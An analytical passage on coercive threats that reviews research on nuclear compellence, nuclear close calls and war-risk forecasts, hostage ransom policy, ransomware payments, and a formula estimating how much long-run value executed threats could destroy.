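Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from doing something, while compellence uses one to make someone do something, such as give up territory or pay. *Credible Commitments* attributes the difference between them to timing, initiative and monitoring. A state that wants to deter an invasion can set up a tripwire and wait as long as necessary, because the opponent has to make the next move. A state that wants to compel has to set a deadline, act when it passes and check that the other side has complied. For these reasons, threats work best for deterrence and promises for compellence.

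When Alice demands money from Bob, she is trying to compel him, not deter him. A country deterred from invading its neighbour keeps everything it had, whereas Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had never existed. The long nuclear peace is therefore mainly evidence about deterrence rather than extortion. Scholars have also studied deterrence far more than compellence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser's paper on his dataset of such threats, a search of security studies articles published between 1960 and 2006 found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

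### Whether nuclear weapons win concessions

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 military threats intended to compel, made between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, the 210 threats included only ten successes by nuclear states, which succeeded 20% of the time, against 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states succeeded just 16% of the time when their target had no nuclear weapons.

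These figures imply that nuclear states made only about 50 of the threats. With so few cases, the gap between 20% and 32% could be due to chance. If the cases are independent, the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage for nuclear states of about 25 percentage points to an advantage of about one.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that a threat compels when the threatener can either seize what it wants or punish the victim without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because they ruin the territory they are meant to win and do serious political and military harm to whoever uses them. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, adds that states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats when trying to compel. Most of the cases therefore test whether owning nuclear weapons helps, rather than whether threatening to use them does.

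Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that states with the larger arsenal were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. He reasons that a state with more weapons has less to lose in a war and can accept more risk. In the island example, if A lost only 50 in a war, its limit would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

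The two studies measure different things, as Kroenig points out on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare the success of demands made by nuclear and non-nuclear states, while Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other and looks at which won the crisis. His cases come from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which doesn't separate threats that deter from threats that compel, so a state can count as a winner for keeping what it already had. A larger arsenal could help in a crisis between two nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons were useless for extracting concessions.

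Kroenig's result may also be fragile. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that the advantage of superiority disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the statistical model, and that an assured second strike mattered instead. According to a Stimson Center commentary on the dispute, conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few crises in which leaders took serious risks, so adding cases such as the Congo or Angola doesn't help.

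Success rates are a poor measure of coercive power. Another post on Duck of Minerva imagines strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If the other side accepts half the demands of each, the success rates are equal, but the strong states get three times as much. Alice makes a similar trade-off between the size of her demand and her success rate when she asks ten Bobs for 1,000 and accepts that one will refuse. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* note, among other problems, that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. One reviewer, Beardsley, uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how much the results can depend on which side researchers label the challenger.

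States also choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that a state that expects to lose will usually back out early, so the remaining crises are between well-matched opponents and have unpredictable outcomes. Nuclear advantage should matter more when a threat takes the target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, compared with Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20%. At either rate most attempts failed, and since 1945 no state has responded to a refusal by using a nuclear weapon.

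Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suspect that no single account fits all nuclear crises, because some are dangerous contests of nerve and others are not. The safest conclusion to draw about extortion is that nuclear weapons have been less useful for extracting concessions than their destructiveness would suggest.

### Close calls

Mistakes have nearly ended the nuclear peace. In October 1962 American destroyers dropped small depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

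In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the error. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch.

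Someone caught the error in each of the four incidents, but that doesn't show that the danger was small. If each incident had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all four was still 81%. An alarming incident doesn't show that the danger was large either, since other people and checks might have stopped a launch if the first check had failed.

These incidents mattered because nuclear threats can be carried out by accident. Baumann's argument that two perfect predictors would never carry out a threat does not apply when a cloud can be mistaken for an attack. Brinkmanship also works only because events can get out of control, so leaders who use it have to keep some of the accident risk that safety engineers try to eliminate.

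### How likely a nuclear war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons, 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public on the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. It also collected earlier surveys. The table gives median answers, and its last column extends each annual rate over a hundred years.

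| Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 50% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
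| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | Same | 10% | 0.5% | 39% |

The rows describe different events, so they aren't directly comparable. No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after 2005, so either the experts of 2005 were too pessimistic or the world was lucky. Experts in the 2024 survey disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

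Williams and colleagues also asked about smaller events before 2030. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, at 1%, and the chance of an inadvertent one, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack, at 1.3%. Superforecasters gave 0.5% and 0.1%, so only they thought an inadvertent detonation much less likely than a deliberate one. The median expert would raise their forecast of a catastrophe fourfold after a deliberate detonation. Someone who started at 5% would move to 20%, and so would still expect the war to stop short of 10 million deaths.

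Some individual estimates are higher. Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year* reports that Gross puts the expected wait at about 35 years and calls his estimate crude. At 2% a year, however, the chance of war reaches one half after about 35 years, and the average wait is 50 years.

Small annual risks add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares them to the risk for a frequent flyer, who has a 1% chance of a long delay on each flight and will probably have at least one long delay in a hundred flights. If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one war is about 63%. The next table also gives the chance that a world with each level of risk would have avoided war for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

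| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% but only weak evidence against 1%, since a 1% annual risk would still leave about a 45% chance of no war over that period. Someone who thought annual risks of 0.1% and 1% equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

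The record may be even weaker evidence than it seems, because people can look back on a long peace only if they are alive. Suppose the risk had been 1% a year and any war would have killed half of humanity. Across all the ways history could have gone, about 61% of the people alive in 2026 would look back on an unbroken peace, although only 44% of the histories had one. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people in this way. The effect is negligible if a war would have killed 10 million people, about 0.1% of humanity, but if any war would have killed everyone, only people in peaceful histories would be alive to look back.

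### Nuclear threats in 2026

The treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals lapsed in February 2026. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that it also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped these inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine further disrupted them, so the two countries relied largely on their own intelligence even before the treaty lapsed. By Fearon's reasoning, losing the inspections may matter as much as losing the limits, because each side now has less reason to believe the other's claims about its forces.

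Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese report, describes a Russian offer to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says it has had no reply. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, which refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. France has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal.

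On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Ronald Reagan used in 1984. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

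Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) notes that Medvedev has made such warnings several times since 2022 and holds little direct power. *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that he says Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine because it has had no direct need to.

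In December, Medvedev claimed that Russia could strike Britain, France and Germany first without retaliation, because nothing would be left in Europe and the Americans would stay out, according to Standart's Bulgarian report *Медведев сплаши Макрон и Бърнам. Остра заплаха към Франция и Великобритания*. This amounts to denying that Britain and France could strike back, though both keep submarines at sea to convince others that they could. Such threats are easy to make, and governments have learned to discount them. That habit is dangerous because governments might also dismiss a sincere Russian warning, as Berlin did in July 1914.

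Williams and colleagues found that experts partly agreed on what would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk by a quarter, and that six such policies together would halve it. But they gave the network only a 15% chance of being built.

### Threats that hurt only one side

Nuclear states have had strong reasons not to carry out their threats, but Alice might have none of them. In the island example, A would gain 10 from a successful threat and lose 100 in a war, so a plain threat to start a war is worth making only if B gives in more than 91% of the time. Alice's threat to press her button is worth making if Bob gives in more than a third of the time.

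Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings are reassuring about nuclear blackmail, but their explanation also predicts that threats will work better when carrying them out does less harm to the threatener. If nuclear weapons fail to compel because using them to punish also hurts the state that uses them, then someone who could create what Bob hates on her own property, with little harm to herself, would have the tool that nuclear states lack.

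Nuclear rivals also care about many of the same things. Both want a habitable planet with cities and trading partners, and neither can destroy all of this for the other without losing much of it too. Baumann suggests in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that making people's values more similar would make threats less attractive, because any harm would be more likely to also hurt the threatener. If Alice and Bob have very different values, they lack this protection, because Alice can threaten a harm that only Bob minds. If Bob has scruples about hurting anyone, he may also have no equivalent of a second strike.

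The nuclear record also involves very few states. Williams and colleagues asked about five hostile pairings, such as India and Pakistan or Russia and NATO. If their experts' annual risk of 0.24% is divided evenly among them, each pairing accounts for about 0.05%. A future with a thousand equally dangerous pairings would have about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year, assuming the pairings are independent.

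A settlement meant to last for millions of years needs an annual risk of catastrophe that keeps falling, because even a low constant risk adds up. At 0.05% a year, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without a catastrophe is less than 1%. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only about 18%. Better sensors and inspections might keep reducing the risk from nuclear weapons, since so many of the known close calls were errors. They would do less to stop an extortionist who has accurate information and carries out her threat because she loses almost nothing by it.

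## Ransom, kidnapping and the record of refusing to pay

Kidnappers resemble Alice more closely than nuclear states do. They want money or some other concession, and they can kill a hostage at little loss to themselves. They have also made enough demands for researchers to compare governments that pay with governments that refuse.

The United States has refused hostage-takers' demands since March 1973, when gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing the news, the gunmen murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general policy. Britain also refuses to pay ransoms. Several other Western governments reportedly pay but deny it.

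### Whether paying leads to more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied politically motivated kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings in a period as varying randomly around an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. Comparing three groups of countries, they found that concessions to kidnappers in 2001–2013 encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group, compared with 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

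The following table shows how often someone made a concession, according to Jenkins's 2018 review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*

| Nationality of the hostages | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
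| Ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Canada | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The two kinds of policy differ less in practice than on paper, because families, employers or other governments may pay even when Washington and London refuse. Some of the ten countries' concessions are probably missing from the record, since governments hide them.

Todd Sandler describes paying as "trading one for one" in Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, because each concession frees one hostage and leads to the capture of roughly one more. If each ransom led to half a kidnapping on average, and the government paid for those hostages too, one ransom would lead to one further kidnapping in total. The total would be nine if each ransom led to nine tenths of a kidnapping, and the kidnappings would continue without end if each led to one.

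New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It counted 1,185 Western hostages since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. France and Britain had almost the same number of hostages, although they have similar populations and opposite policies. Jenkins reports that Loertscher and Milton, who studied jihadist kidnappings for West Point, also found little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality.

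These results conflict less than they seem to, because Brandt and colleagues measure how many more kidnappings follow when kidnappers succeed, while New America compares countries' totals. Ransoms could have increased kidnappings of French citizens even if France's total never exceeded Britain's, because fewer French than British people may have been in dangerous places. Neither comparison settles whether paying ransoms increases kidnappings unless we know how many citizens of each country were in those places.

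Jenkins also notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. If the group grew there for reasons unrelated to ransoms, kidnappings of Europeans and ransoms for them would have risen together, and the model might overstate how much ransoms encourage kidnapping. The databases also differ. New America's, for example, includes hostages taken by pirates, whom Jenkins's figures leave out.

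Kidnappers often take whoever is available, and criminal gangs sometimes sell their captives to terrorists. If kidnappers don't know a victim's nationality in advance, a country's refusal to pay ransoms can't deter them from taking its citizens in particular. The refusal makes kidnapping less profitable in general, while ransoms paid by other countries make it more profitable.

### What happens to the hostages

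Refusing to pay appears to put hostages at greater risk. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. The closest comparison is among ISIS's hostages in Syria. ISIS released 14 of 16 continental Europeans, but murdered three of four Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. For a rough calculation, suppose that a country that refuses to pay has 100 citizens taken hostage, and that paying would raise the number to 187, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. At a 12% death rate, about 22 of the 187 would die, so refusing saves lives only if fewer than about 22 of the 100 die. If refusing accounted for the whole difference between 12% and 47%, 47 of the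 100 would die, more than twice as many as if the country paid.

Refusing to pay probably doesn't fully explain why jihadists have killed American hostages. Jenkins thinks their hatred of the United States is a major factor. French cases offer some evidence that policy also matters, since 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after France moved in 2010 towards paying less and attempting more rescues. But some of those hostages died during raids or in reprisal for them, so the deaths don't show the effect of refusing alone.

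The calculation also leaves out people killed in terrorist attacks funded by ransoms. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* reviews a study of two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023 that found attacks sometimes, but not always, increased after ransoms. The small number of cases makes it hard to generalise.

### Kidnappers who don't need to be paid

Jenkins notes that kidnappers may not know about a government's refusal to pay, may not believe it or may not care, as with Bob's policy. The United States gave them reason not to believe it in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. As the kidnappers released some hostages, they seized others, so they still had people to trade.

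The bigger problem is probably that some kidnappers care little whether they are paid. ISIS murdered hostages partly to attract recruits and frighten other governments into paying. In terms of Baumann's ratios, ISIS lost little or even gained by killing a hostage, so it needed few ransoms to make kidnapping worthwhile. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, studied 140 insurgent groups and linked kidnapping to their efforts to tax and govern local people. Refusing ransoms does nothing to prevent kidnappings meant to enforce obedience.

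Refusal can also move a threat to someone else. When Argentina's government refused the demands of urban guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas turned to kidnapping company executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected officials by shifting the danger to executives.

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused a demand to free 150 prisoners, and kidnappings continued there too. Kidnappings declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after the authorities suppressed the guerrillas, often brutally. In Brazil the police reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time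 of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, and torture was common.

### Paying, but slowly and not much

Insurers take a middle course between paying whatever kidnappers ask and refusing to pay. Shortland (2016), in *Governing kidnap for ransom*, explains that a large ransom for one hostage creates a boom in kidnapping, which raises costs for every insurer. Each insurer would like the others to bargain hard while it settles its own cases quickly, so they need a way to discipline one another.

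About 20 firms sell kidnap cover at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. They compete for customers but follow the same rules for negotiating, and Lloyd's can exclude any firm that breaks them. Outsiders can't easily undercut these firms because victims rarely talk about their ransoms, so an outsider can't price the insurance. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016), Shortland writes that most kidnappings can be settled for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

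The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance* puts a hostage's chance of survival at about 97.5% when professional insurers and negotiators are involved. This rate isn't comparable with those for ISIS hostages, because the kidnappers insurers deal with mostly want money and so have a reason to keep their hostages alive. But it suggests that negotiators can hold ransoms down without getting many hostages killed.

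Low ransoms deter kidnapping because kidnappers have to spend money before they can demand a ransom. Suppose a kidnapping costs a gang 20,000, counting wages, guards and the risk of prison. A ransom of 25,000 leaves a profit of 5,000, while a ransom of a million leaves 980,000. Insurers can therefore make kidnapping barely profitable by keeping ransoms low, without ever refusing to pay.

Governments lack this discipline. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Shortland points out that they have no obvious budget limit, often prefer a quick settlement to a cheap one, and have no international body to stop one government's payment from raising the price for the next. Terrorists also torture or kill hostages from refusing countries to pressure governments that are still negotiating. A country that refuses may therefore raise the ransoms demanded for other countries' hostages as well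 as endanger its own.

### Italy's frozen bank accounts

A 1991 Italian law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's relatives, to try to stop them from paying a ransom. It worked like a commitment never to pay, except that the state imposed it on families who would usually have preferred to.

Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared in Italy during the 1990s, but it had already fallen far from its peak in the late 1970s. Besides the ban on ransoms, police pressure, changing politics and the profits of the drug trade could explain the decline. Jenkins says that outlawing ransoms had little apparent effect in Italy or Colombia. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, however, conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may change how long hostages are held and how often they die.

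Italy's experience also shows that punishing threats more heavily can make people more likely to carry them out. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, examined Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and less common when it later raised the penalty for murder. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing his hostage, so a group that punishes people for making threats should punish them much more heavily for carrying them out.

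### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some do only that. Nobody counts all the payments, so each published figure covers only some of them. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, publishes the totals and payment rates reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) summarises reports from financial institutions compiled by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, publishes figures on its own clients, including those in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and Paganini (2025), *Ransomware payments hit record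 low*. The security company Sophos surveys organisations for its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026).

| Who compiles it | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $820 million paid in 2025, and 29% of victims paid | Misses payments it can't trace |
| FinCEN | $1.1 billion paid in 2023, less in 2024 | Covers only what institutions report |
| Coveware | 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 | Covers only its own clients |
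| Coveware | 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026 where gangs only stole data | Same |
| Sophos | 48% paid in the 2026 report | Covers only victims whose data gangs encrypted |

Totals for ransomware payments are probably too low, because firms like Chainalysis count only what they can prove almost beyond doubt (Marrinan 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). Chainalysis first put payments in 2024 at $813 million and later raised this to $892 million, and its total for 2025 may eventually pass $900 million. Estimates of the share of victims who pay differ mostly because they cover different groups of victims, so none of them gives the rate for all attacks.

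The downward trend in payment rates is clearer than their level. Chainalysis's figure fell from 79% in 2022 to 63% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, and Coveware's has been falling for six years. One reason is that gangs can't prove they have deleted stolen data. Paganini reports that large firms refuse to pay because paying rarely stops a leak. Alice has the same problem as the gangs if Bob doubts that she will leave him alone after he pays.

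So far, refusing to pay hasn't reduced the number of attacks. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025 while total payments fell by only 8%, so gangs collected about 39% less per claimed victim but made up most of the loss by attacking more often. The median payment also rose more than fourfold, to nearly $60,000. If an attack costs a gang $5,000 and each paying victim hands over $60,000, the gang profits as long as more than about 8% of victims pay, so even a 15% payment rate would be enough.

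Insurers haven't managed ransomware as well as kidnapping. According to King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, they paid the first small ransoms without question so that customers could get back to work. In the same piece, Shortland says that Russia protects some gangs, which lets them operate openly. Her *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that participants at a workshop on the two crimes agreed that the rules for negotiating with kidnappers can't simply be copied for ransomware.

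### Banning payment

Some governments are trying to make refusal compulsory. North Carolina and Florida forbid state and local bodies to pay ransomware gangs. In January 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and energy companies. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying. That July the government announced it would go ahead with the plan.

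Public bodies are a sensible place to start a ban, since Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments paid, more than in any other sector. Ransomware gangs want money, so they have more reason than ISIS to respond to a ban. But the gangs have to believe the ban will hold, and if they do, they may attack private companies instead, as the Argentine guerrillas did. A fall in attacks on the public sector would show that a ban worked only if attacks elsewhere had held steady.

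People also find ways around bans when someone they love is in danger. According to the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, Nigeria tried and failed to criminalise ransom payments in 2022, and Nigerians increasingly raise ransoms by appealing on social media. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Paying terrorist ransoms* describes a review of 20 countries that found large differences between what they say about ransoms and what they do.

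### When the stakes rise

Kidnappers and hackers make new demands all the time, so a government that refuses one can hope to discourage the next. Each refusal also risks only one life or one company's files. But with a single threat to do something catastrophic, there may be no later threats to discourage, and even a small chance that the threatener is serious could make giving in look better.

The United States was less strict about refusing demands when more lives were at stake. Jenkins writes that when hijackers seized an airliner, the government put the passengers' safety first, and nobody considered refusing a demand to change course. Changing course was a small concession compared with losing a plane, but larger ones followed. In 1985 hijackers in Lebanon demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages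 were free. It denied that the earlier releases were connected to the hijacking. Washington said its only concession was a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving in to hijackers no longer protected the passengers, because the hijackers might fly the plane into a skyscraper. The government considered shooting down airliners with everyone on board. Officials became willing to sacrifice a whole plane only when they thought that complying would lead to even more deaths.

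## Estimates of how much long-run value threats would destroy

Ransoms take a tiny part of the world's income, but threats between groups that control whole galaxies could do far more damage. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats use 1% of all resources to create the worst things possible. The future then loses 2 percentage points of its value if bads and goods have equal weight, and is worse than nothing if bads have 100 times the weight of goods.

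### How the loss grows

Let s be the share of resources that people spend on executed threats, and w the weight of bads relative to goods. If people use everything else as well as possible, the future's value, as a share of the best possible, is:

V = (1 − s) − ws

When s is 1%, V is 99% − 1% = 98% if w is 1, and 99% − 100% = −1% if w is 100. The footnote gives only these two results, and the calculations that follow extend it.

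V is zero when w = (1 − s)/s. At s = 1% this break-even weight is 99, so a weight of 100 makes the future's value slightly negative.

| Weight of bads (w) | V if s = 0.1% | V if s = 1% | V if s = 5% | V if s = 10% | Share at which V reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 95% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 89% | 45% | −10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 89.9% | −1% | −405% | −910% | 1% |

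Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. For them, w is effectively infinite, so any executed threat that causes such suffering makes the future worse than an empty one, however small s is.

The formula suits views on which value grows in proportion to resources. On those views, only the average of s matters. At w = 10, for example, a future certain to spend 1% of its resources on executed threats is worth 89%, the same as a gamble with a 5% chance of spending 20% and a 95% chance of spending nothing.

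A bounded view that puts separate, equal caps on goods and bads treats the certain loss and the gamble very differently. Misery across 1% of the universe's reachable stars is far more than enough to reach the cap on bads, so the certain loss cancels all the good. The gamble keeps 95% of the value on average, because nothing goes wrong 19 times out of 20. On such a view, whether anyone ever carries out threats on a large scale matters much more than how large the scale is.

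### What victims hand over

Victims can also lose resources without anyone carrying out a threat. Let e be the share of all resources that threateners extort, and u how well they use it in the victim's eyes, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as the victim's own use). The formula becomes:

V = 1 − s(1 + w) − e(1 − u)

If threateners extort 10% of all resources and waste them, the loss is 10 points whatever weight, w, the victim gives to bads. Executed threats would cause the same loss if the share of resources used to carry them out, s, were 5% with w at 1, or 0.9% with w at 10.

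Baumann's example gives a rough idea of how e and s might compare. When Bob pays nine times out of ten, Alice collects 900 on average for every 50 she spends on pressing the button, so e is 18 times s. If s is 1% and Alice wastes what she collects, the loss from extortion is 18 points, while the loss from executed threats is 2 points at w = 1 and 11 at w = 10. Executed threats are the greater loss only if w is above 17. When Bob pays a third of the time, Alice spends as much on pressing the button as she collects, so executed threats are the greater loss on any view that gives bads any weight.

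Extortion alone can take everything a victim has, but it can't push V below zero. Refusing to pay lowers e but may raise s, so refusing is riskier for people who give heavy weight to bad outcomes.

### What the rest of the future is worth

Both formulas assume that people would otherwise use every galaxy perfectly, which MacAskill considers very unlikely. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought's essay, he raised this estimate to close to 10% because of some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after a closer analysis.

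This figure provides little information about threats. In Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill gives it as his own best guess, after an argument for optimism that sets aside risks of astronomical suffering. He calls this omission "a big caveat". To include threats, we can replace the perfect future with one worth g. If the resources spent on threats would otherwise have produced nothing of value, then V = g − ws.

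| Weight of bads (w) | Share of resources that cancels a future worth 5% | Share that cancels a future worth 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Executed threats would cancel a much larger share of the future's value if the future were already less than perfect. At MacAskill's lowest weight, four, spending 1% of resources on executed threats would cancel 40% to 80% of the value he expects. At his highest weight, ten, it would cancel all of it.

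Threats may still not be the biggest problem. On MacAskill's figures, the future falls 90 to 95 points short of the best possible even without threats, and at w = 10 and s = 1% they would remove another 10. To match the shortfall from missed opportunities, threats would have to consume about 9% of resources at w = 10, or 23% at w = 4. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and he thinks it's hard to do much about risks of astronomical suffering. He therefore suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

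Averages also don't show which futures threats would spoil. Suppose one future in ten achieves everything through trade and the other nine are worth nothing, so that g is 10%. If threats consume 10% of resources in the trading futures and none elsewhere, s averages only 1%. But at w = 10, each trading future is worth −10%, which is worse than the other futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that threats could make futures with trade and compromise worse than extinction.

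Spreading power more widely may not help. It makes trade more promising, because more moral views are likely to have something to trade with, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to threaten the others. In a comment under the summary, Moorhouse suggests that the expected amount of bad could grow with the number of parties about as fast as the amount of good.

### What people have guessed

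Nobody seems to have published a forecast of s. The 1% in the footnote is an illustration, and Althaus's 2026 essay on fanaticism uses the same round number in its discussion of how much of the universe fanatics might need to cause astronomical suffering. Other published judgements cover related questions.

| Who | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Threats could cost the future much of its value or make it worse than nothing | Argument, with 1% as an example |
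| MacAskill | The future is worth 5–10% of the best possible if humanity survives | Personal best guess, with astronomical suffering set aside |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Blackmail will take up few resources | One sentence of argument, no figure |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | People will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones | "Wild guesses" |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | The risk of astronomical suffering isn't negligible | Argument, no figure |

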